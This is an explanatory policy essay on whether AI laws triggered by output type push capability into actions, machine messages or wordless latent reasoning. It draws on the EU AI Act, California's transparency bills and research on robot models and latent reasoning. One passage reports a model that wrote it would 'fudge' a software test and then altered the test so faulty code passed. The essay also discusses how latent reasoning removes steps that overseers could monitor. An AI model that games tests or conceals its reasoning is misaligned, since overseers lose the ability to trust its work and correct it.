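# AI rules defined by type of output and whether they push capability out of sight

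## What a scope rule is and what AI systems put out

Every law on artificial intelligence needs a scope rule, which determines which systems, products or firms the law applies to. The feature that brings a system under the law is the trigger. In some laws, the trigger is the form of a system's output. These laws impose duties on AI that produces text, images, audio or video, and leave other AI to other rules or to none. People disagree about how this affects the way developers build AI. Some think such rules reward developers for building systems whose abilities show up as actions, messages between machines, or internal computation that nobody sees. Others defend regulating visible output because it is what people see, believe and act on. A third group thinks developers choose designs for performance and cost, and that the law has little influence on those choices.

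### Triggers

An output trigger covers a system based on its output modality, the form its output takes (text, image, audio, video). A compute trigger covers a model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP); the EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ and California's SB 53 sets one at 10²⁶. A use trigger covers any system used for a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending, regardless of how the system works. A size trigger covers developers above a set revenue or headcount, which exempts small firms.

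*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on regulating the most capable models, recommends picking the trigger that matches the law's aim. Its practical tests for a trigger include how early a developer can find out that the law covers it, how easily anyone can measure the trigger, and whether outsiders can check the measurement. Output modality does well on all three. A developer knows before training starts whether the product will produce language or images, and anyone who uses the product can confirm this. Training compute is harder for outsiders to check because they may need access to a data centre. The drawback of using output modality as a trigger is that the developer also chooses it.

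Scope rules based on type of output are common, at least on paper. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU. Seventeen define general-purpose AI (the EU's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) or something close to it. Fifteen of those set their scope by a written description, by the kind of content a model produces, or by both. Eighteen of the 52 definitions collected define generative AI only by its output, so they mention none of the six features the researchers looked for, such as scale or range of tasks.

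But most of this is in guidance and strategy documents, and only five binding instruments in the sample define the class. A developer loses nothing by matching a definition in a strategy paper. So the count is good evidence of how officials think about AI, but only weak evidence that they are pressuring developers to change their designs.

### From input to output

An AI model converts its internal computation into a particular type of output only near the end. In the language model behind a chatbot, for example, software splits the user's sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. The network's layers then repeatedly rework these lists, mixing in information from the rest of the sentence. The lists, called latent representations, mean nothing to a person who looks at them. At the end, a small component that engineers call a head or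 a decoder turns the last list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the generality of these models to the middle of that process, the internal representation, which lets a model do jobs nobody specifically trained it for.

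With a different last component, the same middle can feed outputs other than text. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics built a robot model, *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026), that produces words, video and movement together. Camera frames, a written instruction, the robot's recent movements and the state of its body each pass through a small encoder, and one network turns them into a shared set of latent representations. From these, it writes a description of how the scene should change and what the robot should do. The network's internal state at the end of that text is then condensed into a single dense list of numbers, called z. A second network starts from random noise and, guided by z, refines it step by step into a video of the expected future and the next sequence of motor commands. Video and movement have separate parameters only in the encoders and two lightweight output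 heads, and they share the heavy computation in between. This sharing seems to do little harm to performance, since the same trained model completed 93.5% of tasks on a simulated two-armed robot benchmark, the second-best average among the methods its builders compared.

Collins, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TAPESTRY*, went a step further and retrained CogVideoX-2B, a video-generating network, to drive a two-armed robot without generating any video. The network works on video patches of 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 numbers, while one moment of the robot's movement takes 20. A grid of 64 × 20 = 1,280 adjustable numbers converts the movement into a patch, and the same grid, transposed, helps convert the result back. These are the only parameters the team added. The software never runs the video decoder while the robot is working. It produces each chunk of movement in 84 milliseconds on one consumer graphics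 card, about 44 times as fast as an optimised version of DreamZero, a robot model that predicts video frames alongside its actions.

The figure of 1,280 makes the switch look easier than it was. Collins and colleagues also retrained the whole video network on 32 high-end processors. A version trained only on video and movement together scored 78% on a simulated benchmark when it also generated the video, but failed catastrophically when it had to produce movements alone. They had to train specifically for producing movements without video.

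Other teams are building similar systems. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which one network handles both predicted video and actions. *SUAVE* (2026) adds language to the shared network and drops the separate action head that earlier designs used.

### Four kinds of output, four systems

A scope rule depends on where the results of an AI system's computation go. Rendered output reaches a person in a form they can read, see or hear. Action output carries out an operation, such as sending a web request, clicking a mouse or turning a motor. Machine-to-machine output goes to another program without a person seeing it. Latent representations may never leave the model, and they count as output only in the loose sense that the network produces them.

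These kinds of output differ in where they go, not in what they are made of. An AI agent built on a language model may write its mouse clicks as short strings of text, which another program processes before anyone could read them. Whether such a system "generates text" is a real legal question.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a case that involves two kinds of output. A company gives an AI agent the goal of promoting its business, and the agent prompts a social platform's own AI, which writes a post. The prompt is machine-to-machine output, and the post is rendered output. The platform rules are written for cases where a user deliberately created something, and here it is hard to identify such a user.

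Four systems cover most of the range:

- A chatbot takes a question and answers in words. Nearly everything it does for its user is rendered.
- A video generator turns a written description into a clip. The clip is rendered output, and the product has no other purpose.
- A browser agent takes an errand, such as booking the cheapest train on Friday, and then clicks, types and submits forms on web pages. Its user may see nothing but a booking number at the end.
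- A robot controller takes camera images and an instruction, plans in latent representations, and emits motor commands. It has no screen. The robot that Collins and colleagues built comes close to this.

Existing law already fits browser agents poorly. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that the rules for web content assume a human visitor, so when an agent handles personal data on a user's behalf, it is unclear whether the user, the agent's provider or the publisher is responsible. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone designed browser agents to create this legal gap, and such gaps can arise unintentionally.

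### Avoidance, evasion, avoision and arbitrage

Suppose a town wants less clutter on its high street and charges a fee for every shop sign with words on it. One baker takes the sign down and pays nothing. This is avoidance, which is lawful and, in this case, what the town wanted. Another baker keeps the sign but covers it whenever the inspector visits, which is evasion and illegal. A third replaces the words with a huge illuminated picture of a loaf, so the baker owes no fee but the street looks worse than before. This is avoision, conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

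The loaf is also regulatory arbitrage, which means changing a product's form to get lighter legal treatment while keeping its function much the same. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in an abstract carried by TaxProf Blog (2010), says arbitrage involves "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". Avoision and arbitrage usually go together, but arbitrage can occur without avoision. If the town had charged the fee to pay an officer who checks the spelling on signs, the loaf would still save the baker money without defeating any purpose of the town's.

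Wu (2003), in *On Compliance & Code*, distinguishes evasion from avoision. Evasion lowers the odds of punishment for breaking the law, as when a speeding driver uses a radar detector. Avoision exploits the gap between a law's purpose and its limits. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to AI. They count a manoeuvre as avoision if it complies with the letter of the EU AI Act, goes against the Act's intent, and benefits the firm. One possible example is a human "veneer", where a firm puts a person between the machine's advice and the final decision, then argues that the system has no real autonomy. They concede that there was still little documentation of such responses to the Act, and they rely heavily on cases from other fields.

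Whether a gap in an AI rule's scope matters depends on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers regulate generated video so that people can tell when a clip is fake, a robot controller that produces no video doesn't undermine that purpose. But if they regulate generated content as a way to keep watch on powerful systems, a powerful robot controller does undermine it, because the rule doesn't cover it.

### Five links

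For output rules to push capability out of sight, five things have to be true.

1. The rule leaves some outputs out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of the main regimes, found that those reaching output do so through a duty of marking, which means embedding a machine-readable sign that content is AI-generated. Under the EU AI Act, it found, an agent's actions come in only through the general duties of whoever deploys it and a requirement for a stop button. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a harsher charge: legal definitions of agents target human-sounding text and miss the engineering, such as tool permissions and access controls, that determines what an agent can do.

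2. Complying costs enough to matter. If a developer can satisfy the law by switching on a watermark, hardly anyone will redesign a product to escape it. A duty to test, document and report is a stronger motive.

3. Redesign is feasible. Collins and colleagues show that it is for one kind of robot, at the price of retraining. That doesn't carry over to everything. A video generator has no way out, because its pictures are the product, and a chatbot's customers want words. The browser agent has more room, since its user wants the ticket and may not care to watch the clicking.

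4. Developers respond to the rule and not to something else. This is the hardest link to establish, since the same design can have an innocent explanation. Collins and colleagues dropped the video for speed, and the reasons they give are engineering ones. Firms also pass up chances for arbitrage, which is the puzzle behind *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog; it cites Fleischer's list of legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, along with plain transaction costs. And firms can lobby. In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), Wu argues that redesigning software to get round a law matters most to large, disorganised groups with little political influence. The leading AI developers are few and rich, so on that account they should try to change the law first.

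5. The result is harder to oversee. Output that nobody renders is not always hidden. A robot arm moves in plain view, and a browser agent can leave records on every site it visits. Still, Ford (2026), in *By Design*, explains why software makes this link plausible. A padlock has to be hard and chunky to do its job, so people can guess the job from the look of it, whereas a computer can show its user one thing while doing something else entirely. A robot controller that never renders its predicted video takes away something a supervisor might have checked before the arm moved, and a model that reasons in latent representations takes away the written steps.

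The argument works only if all five links hold. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

Those who say output rules reward hidden capability accept every step of the argument. Those who defend visible output as the right target deny that the result is harder to oversee in any way that matters, and they say other laws governing what machines do address the gap in coverage. Those who attribute design to performance and cost deny that developers are responding to the rule, and they tend to doubt that compliance costs enough to change anyone's decisions.

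## The argument that output-based rules reward hidden capability

People who distrust output triggers mostly start from an older and broader worry about law and technology. If a law picks out a technical feature, they expect firms to build products that lack the feature and do the same job. Applied to rules on AI-generated content, the argument runs like this:

1. When lawmakers regulate AI by output modality, they use a technical feature as a stand-in for the harms they care about.
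2. A system without that feature can do the same harm.
3. Firms look for the cheapest lawful response to a rule, so when changing a product's form costs less than complying, some firms will change the form.
4. Software makes such changes cheap, since a programmer can keep what a product does and alter how it does it.
5. The forms that an output rule leaves out are actions, messages between machines and latent reasoning (intermediate steps that a model never writes out as words). People find these harder to check than text or pictures.

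Conclusion: output rules push some capability to places where people are less able to see it.

A firm's chatbot might tell customers which shares to buy and why. If a new law made the firm label and document everything the chatbot writes, the firm could respond by rebuilding the product as an agent that places the trades itself. The same model would still choose the shares, but customers would see only a balance and no longer the reasons for each choice.

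The argument doesn't depend on any firm deliberately avoiding the rules. If the law adds costs to one kind of product but not to a rival kind, investment tends to shift to the rival, and engineers who have never read the law end up working on it. This version is more believable than one in which firms plan to avoid the rules, but it is harder to test because no document would record an intent to avoid them.

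### Technical features as stand-ins

Wang and colleagues argue against what they call technical proxies, measurable properties such as training compute that a law uses in place of the risk itself. They understand why lawmakers like these proxies. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its applications share only technical properties, which are easy to define and measure.

But a proxy such as a compute threshold misses a misinformation bot that needs little compute, and may cover a climate model that needs a lot. The threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute. And a law that names one technique gives companies a reason to switch to another that achieves the same result, as European seed producers did when the law covered only one way of altering a plant's genes. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls this perverse innovation. A blog post, *Perverse Innovation*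 (2015), adds that the new seeds may be riskier than the ones they replaced, so a workaround can leave the public worse off.

Wang and colleagues note that some definitions separate general-purpose AI from older systems by whether it produces content or predictions, but most of the failed proxies they describe are compute thresholds. Their argument also applies well to laws that treat generated content as a sign that a system is powerful. Such a law misses the share-trading agent but covers a program that writes weather summaries.

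The argument applies poorly where the content itself is the harm. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, when rules about use and effects are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and caused by the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. One of their candidates is an output-based rule requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people made without consent. If a developer avoids this rule by building a system that makes no pictures, that system can't produce the images the rule is meant to prevent.

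They also concede in a footnote that over- and under-inclusion are problems with precise rules in general. A precise list of regulated uses would have the same problems.

### Three tiers of avoision

Yew and colleagues describe what firms might do with these incentives under the EU AI Act. The Act's penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, give firms a reason to choose avoision over outright evasion. Yew and colleagues sort the possible manoeuvres into three tiers:

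- **Scope.** The firm arranges its product so that the Act doesn't apply.
- **Exemptions.** The firm fits the product into a carve-out. It might release a model as open source but hold back the safety classifiers and watermarking tools, without which hardly anyone in the EU could use it.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the Act applies and aims for a lighter class. It might present a tutoring system as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching, because the Act treats education as a high-risk field.

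Their human "veneer" belongs to the scope tier, because the Act defines an AI system as having some independence from human involvement. Having a person sign off on the machine's advice may not make the product any safer, since people tend to over-rely on such advice and pass on its errors. The Act requires precautions against this over-reliance, but they wouldn't apply to a system that fell outside the Act.

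Output redesign also belongs in the scope tier, because the firm changes the product until it no longer matches the law's description. Yew and colleagues don't discuss it, though one of their examples is similar. A system outside the EU runs separate AI models on a video's speech, pictures and sound, and each model produces tags. An ordinary rule-based program merges the tags into one, and only that tag enters the EU, where people use it to search for videos. The AI models' own output passes only between machines, so the firm can argue that nobody in the EU uses it. The Act's drafters anticipated something like this, and an explanatory passage extends the law to foreign providers whose output is intended for use in the Union.

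The AI Act would still apply to a system that took actions instead of producing text, because its definition of an AI system includes those that output decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The share-trading agent could at most avoid the duties tied to generated content. Switching from text to actions would avoid a law entirely only if that law covered nothing but content.

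### Software as a way round the law

Writers on internet law in the 1990s noticed that software regulates people by making some actions possible and others impossible. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Wu argued that designers can therefore use code to shape behaviour into whatever form the law treats most lightly. The programmer is "not unlike the tax lawyer", looking for places where a law's goals reach further than its wording or its enforcement. Older technologies allowed this too, but code controls behaviour in finer detail and so fits a loophole more exactly.

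One of Wu's examples involves laws that are close to an output trigger. Laws on unsolicited advertising specifically covered the post and the fax machine, and advertisers wrote programs that sent the same messages by e-mail and pop-up window instead. But e-mail also cost almost nothing, so advertisers would surely have moved to it without any fax law. Similarly, a developer who replaces text with actions may be avoiding a rule or may have been going to make the change anyway.

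Wu also gives a condition for when people will pay for a way round a law:

expected benefit > (expected cost of punishment − the reduction the method brings) + price of the method

A driver gains $50 by speeding and faces a 20% chance of a $500 fine. The expected cost is $100, so the driver obeys the limit. A $40 radar detector that always works removes that expected cost, and speeding now leaves the driver $10 ahead. When a method of evasion is perfect, the size of the punishment no longer matters, and compliance depends on the price of the method.

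Avoision saves a firm the cost of complying. Suppose complying with the law would cost the share-advice firm €300,000. Rebuilding the product would cost €200,000, plus €150,000 in lost profit from customers who leave because they want to read the reasons, so complying would be less expensive. Heavier fines would not affect this choice, because the rebuilt product breaks no law.

Wu's theory suggests that the leading AI developers would lobby before they redesigned anything, but it also offers a reason they might not. Successful lobbying relieves every firm under the law, including rivals who paid nothing, whereas the savings from a redesign go to the firm that paid for it. A developer might therefore redesign and leave the lobbying to others. Rivals can copy a design, as Wu grants for tax schemes, but each still has to pay for its own rebuilding.

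Wu argued that file sharing hurt copyright because enforcement had relied on a small number of publishers and record companies, and because most listeners saw little wrong with copying at home. He thought few other laws had weaknesses like these, so he didn't see code as a threat to law in general.

Fourteen years later, *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (Wu, 2017) described how internet entrepreneurs had given up on concealment and on moving abroad. The most successful now used mimicry, shaping regulated conduct to look like unregulated conduct. Wu was fairly tolerant of this, reasoning that nobody re-examines an old law until somebody challenges it, so some avoidance is useful if the authorities enforce the law often enough to force a public argument. Yew and colleagues likewise allow that loopholes sometimes produce worthwhile inventions. A redesign that takes a product outside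 the scope of a content rule could be one of them, if the rule never suited the product.

### Who applies the argument to hidden AI

Wang et al. and Yew et al. both make the general claim that rules tied to technical features encourage developers to redesign their systems, and Wu makes a more guarded version of it. None of them specifically claims that output rules lead developers towards AI that acts or reasons out of sight. That claim is mostly an inference from their work.

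The closest source on visibility is *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a working paper that criticises laws which sort AI into risk levels. Paz argues that as duties increase with risk, firms gain a reason to replace regulated practices with "adjacent, less visible alternatives", and that doing so is rational under competition. Paz bases this on the theory of complex systems and gives no example of a developer doing it. The paper also addresses risk levels rather than output triggers.

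Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs. Most agents run on models that generate text, so the duty covers them, and Chan (2025) argues in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that it then applies to all their outputs, including web requests and mouse clicks. Chan worries that people will mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion. Chan doesn't suggest that developers would switch to actions to avoid marking, and on this reading of the law, switching wouldn't work. This is less clear since the European Commission's *Transparency Obligations Under Article 50 AI Act* excluded source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the duty, because some of an agent's commands might fit that description.

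The inference is even weaker for latent reasoning, in which a model reasons without words. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo worry that developers will stop building models that write out their reasoning. Supervisors can learn a lot from those written steps. In one experiment, a model wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code passed. But Delaney and colleagues attribute the risk to competition, because reasoning without words might perform as well for less money, and they discuss law only as a possible remedy.

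Wordless reasoning could be much more efficient than reasoning in words. *On Keeping Chains of Thought Monitorable* reports that one of its co-authors informally asked some technical AI safety people how much more efficient it would be by the time AI matches humans across the board. The median answer was ten times, with huge variance. These are guesses, but if the true figure were anywhere near that, a labelling duty would hardly affect the decision whether to use wordless reasoning.

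A chatbot that reasons silently and then answers in words still generates text, so a rule triggered by text output applies to it. Hiding the reasoning helps the developer avoid legal duties only if the law attaches those duties to the written reasoning steps themselves. The argument therefore applies much better to systems that take actions than to systems that reason without words.

### The missing cases

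Yew and colleagues have no documented cases of avoision of the AI Act, so they rely on others, such as the seeds and a Chrysler built to count as a light truck. This weakens any claim about how often AI developers redesign around a law, or how much capability moves when they do, but it does less to weaken the claim that they have a reason to. Yew and colleagues were writing in 2025 about a law that would not be in full effect until 2027, so firms had little to avoid yet. A firm that did change a design for legal reasons would also probably call it an engineering decision. That explanation should be used sparingly, though, because a theory that attributes every missing case to secrecy can't be disproved.

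The analogies are also a biased sample, because scholars write up the firms that dodged a law, and few people collect the cases where a firm saw the loophole and complied anyway. The seed and Chrysler cases are good evidence that companies will redesign even physical products to fit a definition, but they don't show how often this happens.

Courts may also close some of these routes. None had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they accept that some of the manoeuvres they describe could prove implausible. Google tried a similar one when sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, arguing that the law didn't cover what it did on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, pointing out that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

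Better evidence would be a developer that sells an ability as text in one country but only as actions in a country with a content rule. Another useful piece of evidence would be a design that worked worse than its predecessor and appeared just after a new duty took effect. None of these writers reports either case.

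## The argument that visible output is the right thing to regulate

When a law targets deception, defenders of output triggers reject critics' claim that output modality is only a stand-in for the harms lawmakers care about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the state's bill on marking AI-generated content, describes a fraud that cost a company in Hong Kong $25.6 million. An employee joined a video call on which a fake chief financial officer ordered money transfers, and everyone else on the call was fake too. The fraud worked because people believed what they saw and heard. A machine-readable mark on the video could have warned them if the fraudsters had left it in place.

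### Who reads a mark

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content, and so to limit deception and manipulation. Under paragraph 67, the duty therefore doesn't target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people can't perceive or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on. The Commission also defines types of content by how people perceive them, with text as something they can read and understand, an image as something they can see, and audio as something they can hear.

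A mark on a browser agent's click would reach the railway's server, but the passenger would never see it. A mark on a latent representation would be even less useful, because anyone able to inspect those numbers already knows that a machine produced them. An auditor would want to know what the numbers mean, which a mark of origin doesn't show.

The point about clicks is a little too strong, because some marked clicks would be useful even if most would not. Software detects the invisible watermark in a picture and alerts people to it. A social platform could likewise detect marked clicks and leave AI agents' likes out of its count. That would address Chan's worry that people will mistake an agent's likes for human opinion.

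### Checking from outside

People can also check output without access to the model. A journalist can make a picture with a company's public image generator, upload it to the company's detection tool, and see whether the tool recognises it. The European Commission says providers must make detection available to anyone likely to be exposed to the content, and it names researchers, the media and online platforms among those who should benefit. California's amended law, SB 1000, requires a free verification tool (text in CalMatters, 2026). To check what a model does in latent representations, the journalist would need access to the model itself and a reliable way of interpreting it.

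This kind of check can show an outsider whether a company marks its output, but not whether an unmarked picture is real. California only requires a provider to recognise its own system's output, partly because general detectors are so poor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a complaint that one detector had judged parts of the US Constitution likely to be AI-generated. The committee's later analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), warns that a screenshot can remove a watermark, and that someone can get a genuine photograph marked as fake by running it through an image generator.

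### Knowing whether the law applies

Small developers need to be able to tell whether a law covers them, preferably without hiring a lawyer. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" but sets no measurable threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test, to limit the burden on the many firms that must check. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

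The output half of this test is easier for outsiders to apply than the compute half. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been. Anyone using one of those 126 could check within a minute whether it writes text, even though its training compute is uncertain.

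SB 1000 also simplified California's test for which systems are covered. The earlier law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The new one drops that threshold, so a developer with a public image generator no longer has to count users. It also gives many small developers a duty they didn't have before.

### The cost of wider wording

A law that required marks on everything an AI system puts out would cover smart meters, factory sensors, source code and messages between programs. Hardly anyone would mistake a voltage reading for something a person wrote. The European Commission accepts that the cost of marking can be disproportionate to the benefit. It exempts some industrial and business output, but only if the output is strictly technical, a fixed group of professionals uses it, and nobody intends it to leave the company. The exemption therefore ends roughly where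 outsiders might be deceived.

TechNet, a trade association with an obvious interest in a narrower law, asked California to exempt business-to-business uses, arguing that providers would otherwise be liable for content their customers produce. Disability Rights California made a more persuasive complaint, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its 2026 analysis. Some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools, and a label could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. SB 1000's author feared that an outright exemption would help bad actors avoid the law. The bill instead delays the duties for systems designed mainly as assistive technology and forbids providers from falsely presenting a system as assistive.

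These are good reasons to keep marking duties narrow, but they don't justify leaving everything else unregulated. A duty to test an agent before release, or to keep records of its messages to other agents, could be worthwhile even if nobody read the messages at the time.

### The reasons given in California and China

The case for California's AI transparency law also concerns what people believe. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) notes that recordings and photographs can be powerful evidence of the truth. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) adds that people can exploit the doubt that fakes create by dismissing genuine recordings as synthetic, which legal scholars call the liar's dividend. In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency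 Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition praises the law for protecting the public from deception.

Even in the dispute over visible labels, both sides argued about the effect on viewers. SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer users such a label. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. The bill's author worried that visible labels would lead people to assume that anything unlabelled was authentic.

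But this purpose doesn't fully explain California's list. The original version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) named text alongside images, audio and video. By June of that year the marking duty left text out, and the Assembly committee explained that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". A fake news article can deceive people as a fake video can, so the law's scope here depended on the state of the technology.

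China kept text in its labeling rules. *New Regulation on AI-generated Content* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wanted labels to help users identify fake information. The regulator also wanted to clarify service providers' responsibilities, an aim that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a label.

### Channel and proxy

Suppose a town limits the noise cars may make because it wants quiet streets. A driver who fits a silencer has done what the town wanted. But if the town is worried about speeding and uses noise to find fast cars, the silencer makes the car harder to find without slowing it down.

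Whether output is the right trigger for a rule depends on what lawmakers are worried about. Deception harms people through output they can perceive, so a developer who gives up that output also gives up the means of deceiving them. The critics' argument applies when lawmakers are worried about what a model is able to do, because its output is only a proxy for that ability.

The purpose-based defence is strong in the first case but doesn't apply in the second, because a warning to the audience does nothing about a model's general capability. Anyone defending an output trigger in the second case has to show that output is a reliable sign of capability, even once developers have a legal reason to change the output.

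### Actions that deceive

Actions can deceive people too, so even a law against deception might miss some of it if the law covers only content. The usual reply is that other duties fill this gap. For example, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to build them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission reads this duty broadly. It can cover agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts, and because interaction can be physical, it can also cover humanoid robots. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the agent has to identify itself whenever interaction is reasonably likely. An invisible mark isn't enough. A firm isn't exempt just because a human could have reviewed the output, which rules out one version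 of the human "veneer" that Yew and colleagues described. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the duty on agents may be more extensive than anticipated.

The reply works well for an agent that haggles by e-mail or phones a restaurant, but less well where nobody has an exchange with the agent. Suppose an agent runs 5,000 social media accounts and uses them all to like the same post. Readers take the large number of likes for popularity, but the platform's ordinary software displays that number, and the agent never addresses anyone. The Commission reads the disclosure duty as requiring a direct, two-way exchange, and it doesn't count a browser action as content that needs a mark. An account that only clicks therefore seems to escape both duties, though it would have to disclose itself if it also answered comments. The EU's ban on misleading commercial practices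 may cover some of these cases if a trader is behind them.

Deception between machines is another gap. If a seller's agent misleads a buyer's agent about a delivery date, a company may lose money before anyone reads the exchange. The Commission excludes exchanges between AI systems whose outputs aren't intended to reach people from the disclosure duty. Even where the duty applies, an agent has to disclose only that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, so it can comply and still lie about the price.

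The reply also depends on the country. According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), California's SB 243 requires a notice to users of "companion chatbots". These are a much smaller class than agents in general. China addresses agents in a separate policy document, which the Cyberspace Administration of China introduced in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

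### Language as a sign of capability

The EU's duties on general-purpose models include documentation and a copyright policy, and, for the most advanced models, safety evaluations and incident reports. None of these duties depends on anyone recognising content as AI-generated, so the type of output is a proxy for capability here. The European Commission defends this proxy in paragraph 19 of its 2025 guidelines, arguing that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It adds that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities."

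That paragraph gives no measurements, but its claim is plausible and useful. Wang and colleagues complained that a compute threshold can cover a climate model. The Commission considers a weather model and a chess-playing model, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Neither generates language or turns text into images or video, so the test correctly excludes both, whereas a test based on compute alone would have included them.

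The case for including image and video generators is weaker. The Commission concedes that they usually have a narrower range of capabilities than language models, and includes them because they can produce many kinds of pictures. That variety is a reason to worry about fakes, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can do many different jobs.

The bigger difficulty is that the Commission's claim doesn't show that a model without language output is limited. If learning to generate language makes a model capable, it follows only that a model that generates language is likely to be capable. A developer could train a network on language, then fit it with an output component that produces only actions, and the network might keep much of what it had learned. Collins and colleagues did something similar with video, turning a video generator into a robot controller that never renders a frame.

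The European Commission's test is only indicative, and in its published answers to common questions the Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose because it shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't mention output modality, so removing text output wouldn't by itself take a model outside the law.

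This safeguard removes some of the clarity that made the trigger attractive. A firm with a powerful robot model that never produces words must still judge whether the model shows "significant generality", the question the test was supposed to avoid. That seems acceptable, since the makers of ordinary chatbots can still rely on the simple test and only the few firms with unusual systems face the uncertainty. But if many capable models stopped producing language, regulators would have to rely mainly on the exception and would need some other way to find those models.

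## The argument that performance and cost, not law, decide the design

Some AI systems already reason, plan or act without writing out or drawing each step for a person. People who doubt that law has much to do with this cite the engineers' explanations, which are about accuracy, speed and cost. Writing a sentence or drawing a video frame takes computation, so skipping that output when the system doesn't need it saves money, whether or not a country has a content rule.

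### Reasoning without words

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token, so it works through a hard problem by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, much as a person uses scrap paper. Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building reasoning models, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A model might try 5 and 5, multiply them to get 25, and then try 3 and 7. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

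Writing a reasoning step down loses information, because the model's latent representation may fit several possible next words but the program has to pick one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes this as collapsing the representation into a single word. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that skips this choice by feeding the network's last latent representation directly back in as the next input. After several of these steps, the model switches to words and gives its answer.

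One latent representation can hold several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel instead of committing to one path early. Coconut did better than a written chain of thought on some logic problems that need a lot of search, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Hao and colleagues say they tried it because language may not always be the best medium for reasoning.

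Published work on this kind of latent reasoning still mostly involves small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a similar method on three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. While the model was reasoning, they replaced the computationally heavy component that scores every word in the vocabulary with a lighter one, which reduced the computation per step. Given 32 attempts at a problem, their models were also more likely than models using comparable methods to solve it at least once.

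### Looping

Recurrent depth, or looping, lets a network compute more before producing each word. The network passes a token's latent representation through the same layers several times, which gives the effect of a deeper network without extra parameters to store. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, has 22 layers and uses them twice, for 44 layer applications. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192.

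The idea appeared in the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model of 3.5 billion parameters, in which four shared layers sit between two opening layers and two closing layers. At 50 loops, each token goes through 2 + (50 × 4) + 2 = 204 layer applications. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that this gave the model an effective compute budget equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model, with no specialised training data. According to Raschka, scores on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while maths and programming scores kept improving.

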